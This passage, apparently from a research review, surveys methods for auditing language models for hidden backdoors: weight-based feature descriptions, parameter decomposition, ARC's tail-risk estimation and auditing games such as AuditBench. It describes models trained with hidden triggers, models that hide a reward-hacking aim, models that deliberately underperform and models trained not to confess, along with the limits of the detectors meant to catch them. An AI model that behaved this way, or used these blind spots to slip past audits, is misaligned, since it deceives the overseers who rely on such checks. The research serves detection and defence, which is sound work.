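Here d_s is the source's decoder vector and e_t is the target's encoder vector. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to reproduce the weight of 5 from the earlier example. If the trigger feature's decoder vector is (2, 0, 1) and the harmful-answer feature's encoder vector is (2, 3, 1), the virtual weight is 2×2 + 0×3 + 1×1 = 5. The calculation uses no prompt, whereas an edge in an attribution graph also depends on the source's activation, which varies with the prompt.

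Virtual weights cover only the direct path between two features. Features also affect each other through attention, and the strength of those effects varies with the input because it depends on which tokens the model attends to. There are also far too many virtual weights to read one by one. The 30 million features that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku form hundreds of trillions of pairs. Many of the large weights are interference weights, which do nothing useful, so an auditor can't find the important ones just by sorting by size.

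### WeightLens

Even a meaningful connection between two features is of little use until somebody knows what the features represent. Researchers usually label a feature by finding the texts in a dataset that activate it most and asking a language model what those texts have in common. A feature for a trigger that never occurs in the dataset would get no label, or a misleading one based on weak responses to other text.

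*Circuit Insights*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces WeightLens, which derives descriptions of features from the weights of the model and its transcoder. To find tokens that might activate a feature directly, WeightLens compares the feature's encoder vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keeps only extreme outliers, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. It then computes the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, again keeps the outliers, and adds the tokens that already describe those features. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model and discards any that fail to activate the feature. The remaining tokens, with forms of the same word merged, are the description. A similar comparison using the decoder vector can add the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the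 output.

The researchers tested the method on about 250 features per layer, using a language model as judge. WeightLens descriptions roughly matched or beat activation-based ones on two measures. The first was whether a description was clear enough for a model to write new text that activated the feature, and the second was whether the feature responded more to such text than to random text. Activation-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on text that does not fit the description. Every method scored poorly on faithfulness, which measures whether strengthening or weakening the feature changes the output as the description implies.

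The lower purity suggests that many features also respond to context that a list of tokens leaves out. WeightLens produced a validated description for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, coverage was worst in the middle layers, where features often respond to specific patterns in context. Activation-based descriptions of the features WeightLens missed were also poor, so switching methods would not give good descriptions of most of them.

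This is a serious limitation for finding triggers. WeightLens keeps only the tokens that activate a feature without any context, on the assumption that these are the ones that truly characterise it. It might label a feature that detects a single strange token. But a feature that activates only after a whole phrase, or in the political conversations that Lamerton and Roger used, would fail the last step because no single token activates it. *Circuit Insights* includes a companion method for features that depend on context, but that method works from a collection of texts, as the older methods do.

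### Splitting up the weights themselves

Another drawback of transcoder features is that they belong to a substitute for the model's MLPs, so a description that uses them partly describes the substitute. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing the model's own weights into pieces. Apollo Research (2025) introduced a first version, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presented a more scalable one, but both demonstrations used toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed all the layers of a small language model using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Goodfire published in May 2026.

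VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activity lies along one direction, V_c, and outputs a proportional amount along another, U_c. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum to the original matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because a network can fit more mechanisms into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

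A second network uses the model's internal activity to estimate the causal importance g of each subcomponent at each token. A value of 1 means the subcomponent is necessary at that token for the model to produce its output, and 0 means that removing all or part of it would not affect the output.

To test these estimates, the training procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m and runs the model with the altered weights:

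W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ m_Δ ≤ 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 must stay at full strength. If g = 0.3, the mask can take any value from 0.3 to 1, and if g = 0, any value from 0 to 1. The output probabilities should stay close to the original model's for every permitted combination of masks. Trying every combination is impossible, so the procedure uses some random masks and some adversarial ones, which it adjusts step by step to change the output as much as possible.

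Requiring that every combination works catches subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would miss them. Removing only one shifts the score by 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

The requirement also discourages decompositions that only fit their training data. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. It would look perfect on those texts but reveal nothing about how the model handles new ones. VPD penalises this because the pieces interfere with each other when the masks switch some of them back on.

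Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks found | Unimportant subcomponents really are removable |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The same, for typical combinations |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g^p over subcomponents and tokens, with p > 0 | The model needs few subcomponents at each token |
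| Frequency minimality | Importance again, more heavily for subcomponents that matter on many tokens | Subcomponents that do unrelated jobs split up |
| Delta | The size of Δ | Little of the matrix remains unexplained |

If all this worked perfectly, researchers could combine explanations of single prompts. Suppose one set of subcomponents reproduces the model's output on prompt x₁ and another set does so on prompt x₂. The subcomponents that x₁ does not need can be removed on x₁ in any combination, so keeping the ones from the second set should not change the output on x₁. The same holds for x₂, so the two sets together should reproduce both outputs. By adding more prompts, researchers could in principle explain the entire network. The circuits that Li and Subramani tried to merge were not guaranteed to combine in this way.

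### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices, and it used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, about 2%, were important at any one token.

The clearest example of reading behaviour from the weights involves attention layers, whose query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of query and key subcomponents would interact at each distance between two tokens. This calculation needs only the weights and one statistic from data, the usual sign of each subcomponent's activity. Across several attention heads, one pair interacted strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones, which suggested that it directs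 attention to the most recent tokens. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others made very little difference.

So the researchers could predict a behaviour largely from the weights and then confirm it. However, both subcomponents of this pair are important on more than 96% of tokens, whereas a backdoor would matter only on rare inputs. The count of 9,972 excludes subcomponents with an average importance below one in a million, so it would miss one that the model needed only for a trigger rarer than that, even if VPD had isolated it. VPD might not isolate such a subcomponent at all, because it learns what to isolate from ordinary text.

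The decomposition is also only approximate. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71 (lower is better), and removing only Δ raises it to 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance at each token raises it to 2.94, a level the original model reached about 12% of the way through its training. That may still be good by the standards of the field. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparable figure, 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but the models differ so much that I would not read much into the comparison.

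The masks reveal a bigger weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks and measured how far the outputs moved from the original model's (as a KL divergence, which is 0 for identical outputs). The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. The researchers don't think perfect robustness is the right target, because an intensive search can exploit random interference in circuitry that the model isn't really using. But they don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations of single prompts to combine into an explanation of the whole model, so the guarantee behind the approach remains unproven even for this small model.

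An example with brackets shows why the damaging masks matter. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". The researchers' smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction alone had 14 members, which formed a simple path from the opening bracket to the closing one. The same 14 failed completely when damaging masks partly restored the others. For an earlier position in the same prompt, a set chosen to withstand such masks had 162 members. An auditor with only the smaller set would have had a simple explanation that omitted most of the computation.

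Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model. When each method used its standard training, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active units. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. With matched training the advantage disappeared, although VPD did better on objectives it had not been trained on. When the researchers gave each method more capacity, the transcoders split their features into narrower ones, while the number of subcomponents VPD used stayed roughly constant. This difference is more telling, because it is what one would expect if VPD were finding structure that is really in the network.

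### Editing the model by hand

A correct description of the weights should also let us predict the effects of editing them. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that were active mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and much less on the same characters elsewhere. They replaced the direction that one of the six writes in with the direction for the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

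For comparison, they fine-tuned small add-on matrices to produce the same change. Fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. Fine-tuning on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit is still decent evidence that they had understood this subcomponent, since the first technique they tried worked. But an auditor can learn little from it about the thousands of subcomponents that nobody has studied.

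### Can a readable description capture a large model?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that this programme can succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They add that compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. They prefer to study higher-level patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking each molecule.

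Goodfire's researchers take the opposite view of the weights, though they were not replying to this essay. They think evidence is mounting that models' parameters contain structure people can find and understand, and are not irreducibly complex.

VPD does not need a short description of the whole model. Its description is about as long as the original matrices, though the part that applies at any one token is short. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, which together contain 1,536 or 3,840 numbers depending on the matrix, so the 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The matrices they describe contain 28 million. An auditor wouldn't have to hold the whole description in mind, just as a programmer can search a million lines of code for a suspicious condition without memorising them. But a person or an automated system would have to label all the subcomponents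 and work out how they interact, which Bushnaq and colleagues did by hand for a few behaviours.

The point about edge cases is harder to answer because a backdoor is an extreme edge case, and a description can reproduce nearly all of a model's ordinary behaviour while omitting it. The gap between a loss of 2.71 and one of 2.94 may come partly from harmless noise and partly from rules that the model rarely uses, and an auditor can't tell these apart from the average loss. To rule out a backdoor, the auditor would need to account for what the description leaves out, however small its effect on ordinary text.

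### The gap in scale

At two bytes per parameter, a one-terabyte model has 500 billion parameters, about 18,000 times as many as the 28 million that VPD decomposed. Later methods have been applied to larger models, but each requires a tradeoff to reach that scale.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, as well as all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small. To test whether a component had a coherent meaning, they asked a language model judge to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated the component and one that belonged to another component. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 62% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Qwen with components from their own method, but only 20% and 22% with components from VPD. This suggests that more computing power alone may not be enough to scale VPD,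 though it doesn't prove that VPD can't scale, because the developers of a rival method ran the comparison and used only one matrix per model.

Cao and colleagues think that the weights alone do not determine the right decomposition, because a matrix can be split in many ways. Their method uses the model's internal activity to choose among these splits, tying each component to a feature that it reads or writes. It also drops the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because that requirement had mixed or negative effects in their tests. The resulting components are easier to interpret and edit, but the training does not ensure that explanations of single prompts will combine into an account of the whole model.

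Yan (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, reports replacing all of a model's attention and MLP matrices at once, after fine-tuning the nonzero values. Another option is to train models that are easier to interpret. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability, and keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remained difficult. This approach also requires training a new model, so it doesn't help someone auditing an existing one.

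Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, came closest to isolating something like a backdoor. They worked with a 12-layer model that has 85 million parameters outside its token vectors. The model had memorised the endings of two standard Python lines, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They looked only for the subcomponents that the model needs on these two prompts, and left the rest of each matrix in one large catch-all component. They found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the two prompts.

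Removing the specific subcomponents erased the memorised endings and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model began to import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. Training had not optimised for this swap, so its success is good evidence that the subcomponents implement the two rules.

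In this case, researchers found a rule in the weights that links a fixed phrase to a fixed output, and they were able to delete it and to rewire it. A simple backdoor has the same form. But the researchers had to supply the phrase, and a rule with an unknown trigger would stay in the catch-all component with everything else the method leaves unexplained.

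## The case for estimating how often a model will fail

An auditor who can't describe every mechanism in a network might still be able to estimate how often it will fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, wants audits to deliver that estimate. In the set-up of its Alignment Research Center post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, M is the model, D is a distribution of inputs, and C is a catastrophe detector, a second system that outputs 1 if the model's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The auditor estimates

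P_{x∼D}[C(M(x)) = 1]

which is the probability that an input drawn from D leads to a catastrophe.

Nobody has to understand the reasoning behind an estimate of how often a model will fail. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical explanation of the network in a formal language, which could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate. This approach avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt that a readable description could capture terabytes of weights.

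For example, suppose that C reports a catastrophe only when an output meets three conditions, and that the explanation shows the conditions are independent. If each holds for one output in a million, all three hold together with probability (10^−6)³ = 10^−18. It would take about 10^18 sampled runs to observe this once, but about three million are enough to measure the conditions separately. The auditor can therefore estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has observed, which makes the approach attractive for hidden triggers.

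### Never assuming that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such an estimate mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but its researcher Michael Winer gives a working rule that an auditor should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a model's parts, so if two neurons are active together on 100 samples, the auditor may not assume that they are active together in general. The rule is this strict because training has shaped the model to look good on the inputs people try, and it may look good only on those.

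Winer illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ over the whole range.

Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, so the values add up to 40. When we estimate S by sampling, we assume that the unchecked numbers have the same proportion of even cases, which gives 40/1,000 = 0.04. For a mechanistic estimate, we can instead assume that even and odd cases are equally common and that one value gives no information about another. We then count each unchecked number as zero, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

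If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average should be within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better. Mathematicians have proved that the two cases are equally common in the long run. The values aren't truly independent, but the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how primes are distributed, implies the kind of cancellation that the estimate relies on.

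The rule can also prevent an estimator from generalizing from tested inputs. *Competing with sampling* describes a function of n bits that outputs 1 on all of 100 tested inputs, although a crude argument puts its average at 0. Without an explanation for the 1s, a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, because it corrects its estimate only for those 100 inputs. If the function always outputs 1, this is badly wrong. ARC answers that such a striking pattern must have a structural cause, which an explanation could point out.

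### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is hard to beat because random samples are usually representative. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights an explanation of roughly the same length as the weights or shorter. Given the explanation and any tolerance ε, G should satisfy

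running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time to run the network once)

average squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

These are the time and error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for instance, G can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network and must be at least as accurate as the average of 10,000 outputs. The principle is not fully formal because it also requires G to be mechanistic.

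An explanation could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC divides each input into a context and a remainder, and has G estimate the average output in a randomly chosen context, because a short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

Even if a good explanation exists, an auditor still has to find it. A second version of the principle therefore calls for an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of compute comparable to training itself. ARC would consider even a doubling of the total compute a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

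ARC aims only to match sampling because some behaviour is effectively random. If a network's average output depends on 1,024 arbitrary values and there is time to check only 512, no explanation can do much better than checking those 512. But training gives a network a lot of structure, so ARC expects that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling will do clearly better on trained networks. The programme depends on this expectation, but the evidence so far comes mostly from untrained networks.

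### Random networks without random samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that a mechanistic method can be more efficient than sampling for multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Each layer of these networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

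For a single unit, the calculation needs no samples. If the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. We can also calculate that the input exceeds 6 about once in a billion times.

Deeper in the network, the values are no longer exactly normal or independent. Wu and colleagues keep track of this with cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher ones are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. Their method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

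1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution, which are known.
2. At each weight matrix, use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the result.
3. At each ReLU or similar function, approximate the function with polynomials, calculate the new cumulants, and drop those above a chosen order K.
4. At the output, read off the mean.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues proved that, for small enough error targets ε, their fastest version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it fell behind sampling at the highest order they tried.

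Cumulant propagation did particularly well on rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so that the average output became a small probability. With a computing budget of about 5,700 samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% even at probabilities around two in a million, 100 times lower. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

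These networks have learned nothing, so they contain no hidden behaviour to find. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stop being random during training and the guarantees no longer hold. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms, again on random networks.

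### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton had already tried to estimate the probability of rare events in trained models, a problem they call low probability estimation. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions that draw each token independently, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish tokens.

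For each model and distribution, the targets were 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling. The idea is to draw inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the event common, then correct for the alteration by weighting each input:

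estimate = average over samples of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if the event happens, 0 if not]

Here p(x) is the input's original probability. Suppose the event requires two particular tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000, so its true probability is one in a million. If q gives each token a probability of 1/2, the event happens in a quarter of the samples. Each of those samples has a weight of (1/500)² = 1/250,000, so the estimate is a quarter of that, or one in a million.

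Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds q one position at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position would raise the target's score, increases the probability of tokens that would raise it, draws new samples and repeats. Because it handles positions separately, it can miss events that depend on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

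Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can handle combinations because it takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk spend more time on inputs that give the target a high score.

Both methods have to find inputs that cause the event, so they fail when the search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of that hash's probability, 2^−256.

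The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs instead of searching. They fit a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores, then calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score and fits a curve based on the normal distribution to that gap.

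Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the vector of activity just before the model computes its output scores. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing the rest. It then pairs the first part from every sample with the second part from every sample, so 65,000 real vectors yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

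Suppose the target requires unusual values of both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 runs. In 65,000 runs, each value turns up six or seven times, but almost certainly never in the same run as the other. QLD pairs values from different runs and estimates the target's probability at about one in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent. QLD doesn't fully follow Winer's rule, because it still assumes the sampled parts are representative.

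To score the methods, Wu and Hilton compared each estimate p̂ with the true probability p:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss function penalises underestimates more heavily, giving a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and several methods often returned zero. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula, ax^c + b, choosing the constants to minimise the loss.

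The two importance sampling methods performed best, with ITGIS better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. QLD came third, and Gaussian Logit Difference barely improved on giving the same estimate for every token. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton nonetheless argues that methods examining a model's internals are more promising. He gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

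### A second look at who won

Fitting the adjustment formula requires the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero because the search had found no input that produced the token. This makes the original result much less reassuring, since auditors most need estimates in those cases.

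The paper also introduces a method that searches the model's internal activity instead of text. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activity just before the output and draws points from it. It then discards the points furthest from producing the target, copies the survivors, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff for that round. After several rounds, some points produce the target. The estimated probability of the target is the product of the fractions that survived each round, so if a tenth survived each of seven rounds, the estimate would be 10^−7.

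When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to guess too high. An auditor worried about catastrophes might accept that bias. But QLD overestimates most for the rarest events, so it could also lead the auditor to investigate negligible risks.

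The paper acknowledges that its estimates are not certified bounds. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tails, and some of the points may not correspond to any possible text. Even the reference values are imprecise at the bottom of the range, where a probability of 10^−9 is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples.

### Forecasts for full-sized models

Two related methods work on much larger models but are closer to ordinary sampling. Jones and colleagues note that a query can produce good answers in testing and still have a small chance of producing a bad one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and use the highest values in a small test set to forecast the highest values in a large deployment.

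They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest score among n queries should rise linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst query is therefore about 0.002 in 10,000 queries and 0.017 in 100,000.

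In tests using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The largest deployments tested were about a thousand times the size of the test sets. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution and that no adversary was adapting to the model.

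Some estimates of how often a model will fail use the probability of one particular harmful sentence as an easily computed stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any answer that a judge model rates as harmful. Its results show why one test per prompt is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

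To avoid so many attempts, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by steering its internal activity towards harmful answers. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. To keep the unsafe version similar to the original, they can mix the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

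They also found that harmless rewording could change the risk by orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk for another, even without a backdoor.

Neither method would reveal a well-made backdoor from clean prompts, because the probabilities they measure there can be identical to an honest model's.

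### False alarms from the detector

A catastrophe detector's false alarms could hide the real catastrophes. Suppose a deceptive model produces a harmful output on one input in a trillion, and the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a million. The detector then flags almost exactly one output in a million, whether or not the model is deceptive. An estimator would have to estimate that rate to within about one part in a million to tell the two cases apart.

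*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* replies that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident. A model that sometimes decides to cause harm should therefore take such actions far more often than one that never decides to, and a rough estimate of the rate should be enough to tell them apart. The argument about the models is convincing, but the detector would still raise false alarms, and the post concedes that ARC does not yet know how to build a good enough detector.

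ARC hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection will provide a better method. It would learn why a model's outputs normally look good, then flag any output that looks good for a different reason. For example, a security camera may show the same picture whether the diamond is in its vault or a thief has tampered with the camera. The method might also flag a backdoor the first time somebody used it, with no earlier example of the trigger. But Winer writes that nobody has formulated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on estimation.

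### Choosing the distribution of inputs

A probability of failure is meaningful only for a specified distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues could easily specify one because they used a normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. No one could work out from the model's weights how often people want homework help or relationship advice.

Winer is willing to learn the distribution of inputs from samples. He thinks the strict rule applies to the model because training has optimised it to look good to us, whereas nothing has optimised the inputs to fool us. In a simple case, an auditor might know that inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The auditor could estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically, which gives a smaller error than running the same samples through the model. But ARC has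 spent little time on realistic cases.

The blog post *ARC's research agenda* objects that models increasingly write other models' inputs, so optimisation has shaped those inputs too. The objection is even stronger for backdoors, because an attacker chooses inputs for their effect on the model.

### Structure that nobody can yet use

The largest gap is between random networks and trained ones. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example of how structure can mislead an estimator. The first layer of a network passes on its input x along with h(x), the answer to a complicated yes-or-no question about x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. But an estimator that models one layer at a time, and can't model how h depends on x, treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates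 a 50% chance that the network outputs 1.

An explanation could fix this by showing that both layers check for the same thing. ARC doesn't yet have a general method for finding or using such explanations. It has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

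Accurate estimation in general would also require solving problems that computer scientists consider infeasible. ARC replies that an auditor needs only the information about the model that was available to the process that created it. This is one reason ARC wants to watch training, which might also help against deliberately obfuscated weights. But the reply describes what a solution would have to do, and an auditor can't yet apply it to any language model.

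### When somebody supplies the trigger

Even a perfect estimate can be falsely reassuring if the input distribution doesn't include attackers. A random five-token input has only about a 3 × 10^−24 chance of matching a particular trigger, but people who know the trigger, like the bank's dishonest customers, will use it on purpose.

Let s be the share of inputs that come from such people. The overall failure rate is

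P(failure) = (1 − s) × P(failure on a random input) + s × P(failure on an attacker's input)

If s is one in a billion and the trigger always works, a model that receives a billion inputs a day will fail about once a day. The first term contributes almost nothing, so estimating it more precisely doesn't help. The second term depends on s, which neither testing nor analyzing the weights can reveal.

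One response is to include an adversary in D. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team, a group that tries to provoke failures, as a random process that generates inputs. The team might never find a bad input, but the process could still have a small chance of producing one, which an estimator could measure and training could reduce. This covers attackers who search in roughly the way the red team does, but not someone who planted the trigger and so already knows it.

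The estimate could also be used to flag a suspicious model instead of predicting how often it will fail. Wu and Hilton propose a distribution that gives every possible input at least a tiny probability, and a definition of catastrophe so demanding that no model would meet it by accident. On that distribution, even a 10^−24 probability of catastrophe would be suspicious. But the estimator would have to distinguish 10^−24 from zero, and the catastrophe detector would have to raise false alarms even less often than that. The tests on small language models went no lower than 10^−9.

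A trigger can be too rare for any alarm to plausibly detect. *ARC's research agenda* credits David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, with the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody has managed to factor. The probability of guessing the factors at random is below 10^−300. ARC hopes to handle such cases by giving the estimator whatever information the model has about its future inputs, so that if this information indicates that the factors will appear one day, the input distribution will include them. But if a person planted the trigger, the model may have no information about who holds it or when they will use it.

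## The case for searching for bad behaviour directly

An auditor can also search for bad behaviour without first explaining the network or estimating how often it fails. On this view, tools for inspecting a model's internals belong in an audit only if they make the search faster or more successful.

Search already works on full-sized models, whereas the strongest results on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights are for random networks. Researchers can also measure how well a search works by planting a behaviour in a model, giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and counting how often the auditor finds it.

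### From auditing games to AuditBench

Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model (the system that scores answers during reinforcement learning) and to hide this aim. Four teams of researchers then tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded. In a later game, auditors had to classify five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that they classified only one of the five correctly.

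Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do the auditing, but tested them on only a handful of models. AuditBench has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of these models readily confessed to it. They report a confession rate of about 9% of test prompts for models trained on transcripts and 51% for those trained on documents.

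To make the models more secretive, the researchers collected confessions with an automated attacker and rewrote them to remove the admissions. They trained some models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning and others with a method called KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO reduced confessions more than fine-tuning did.

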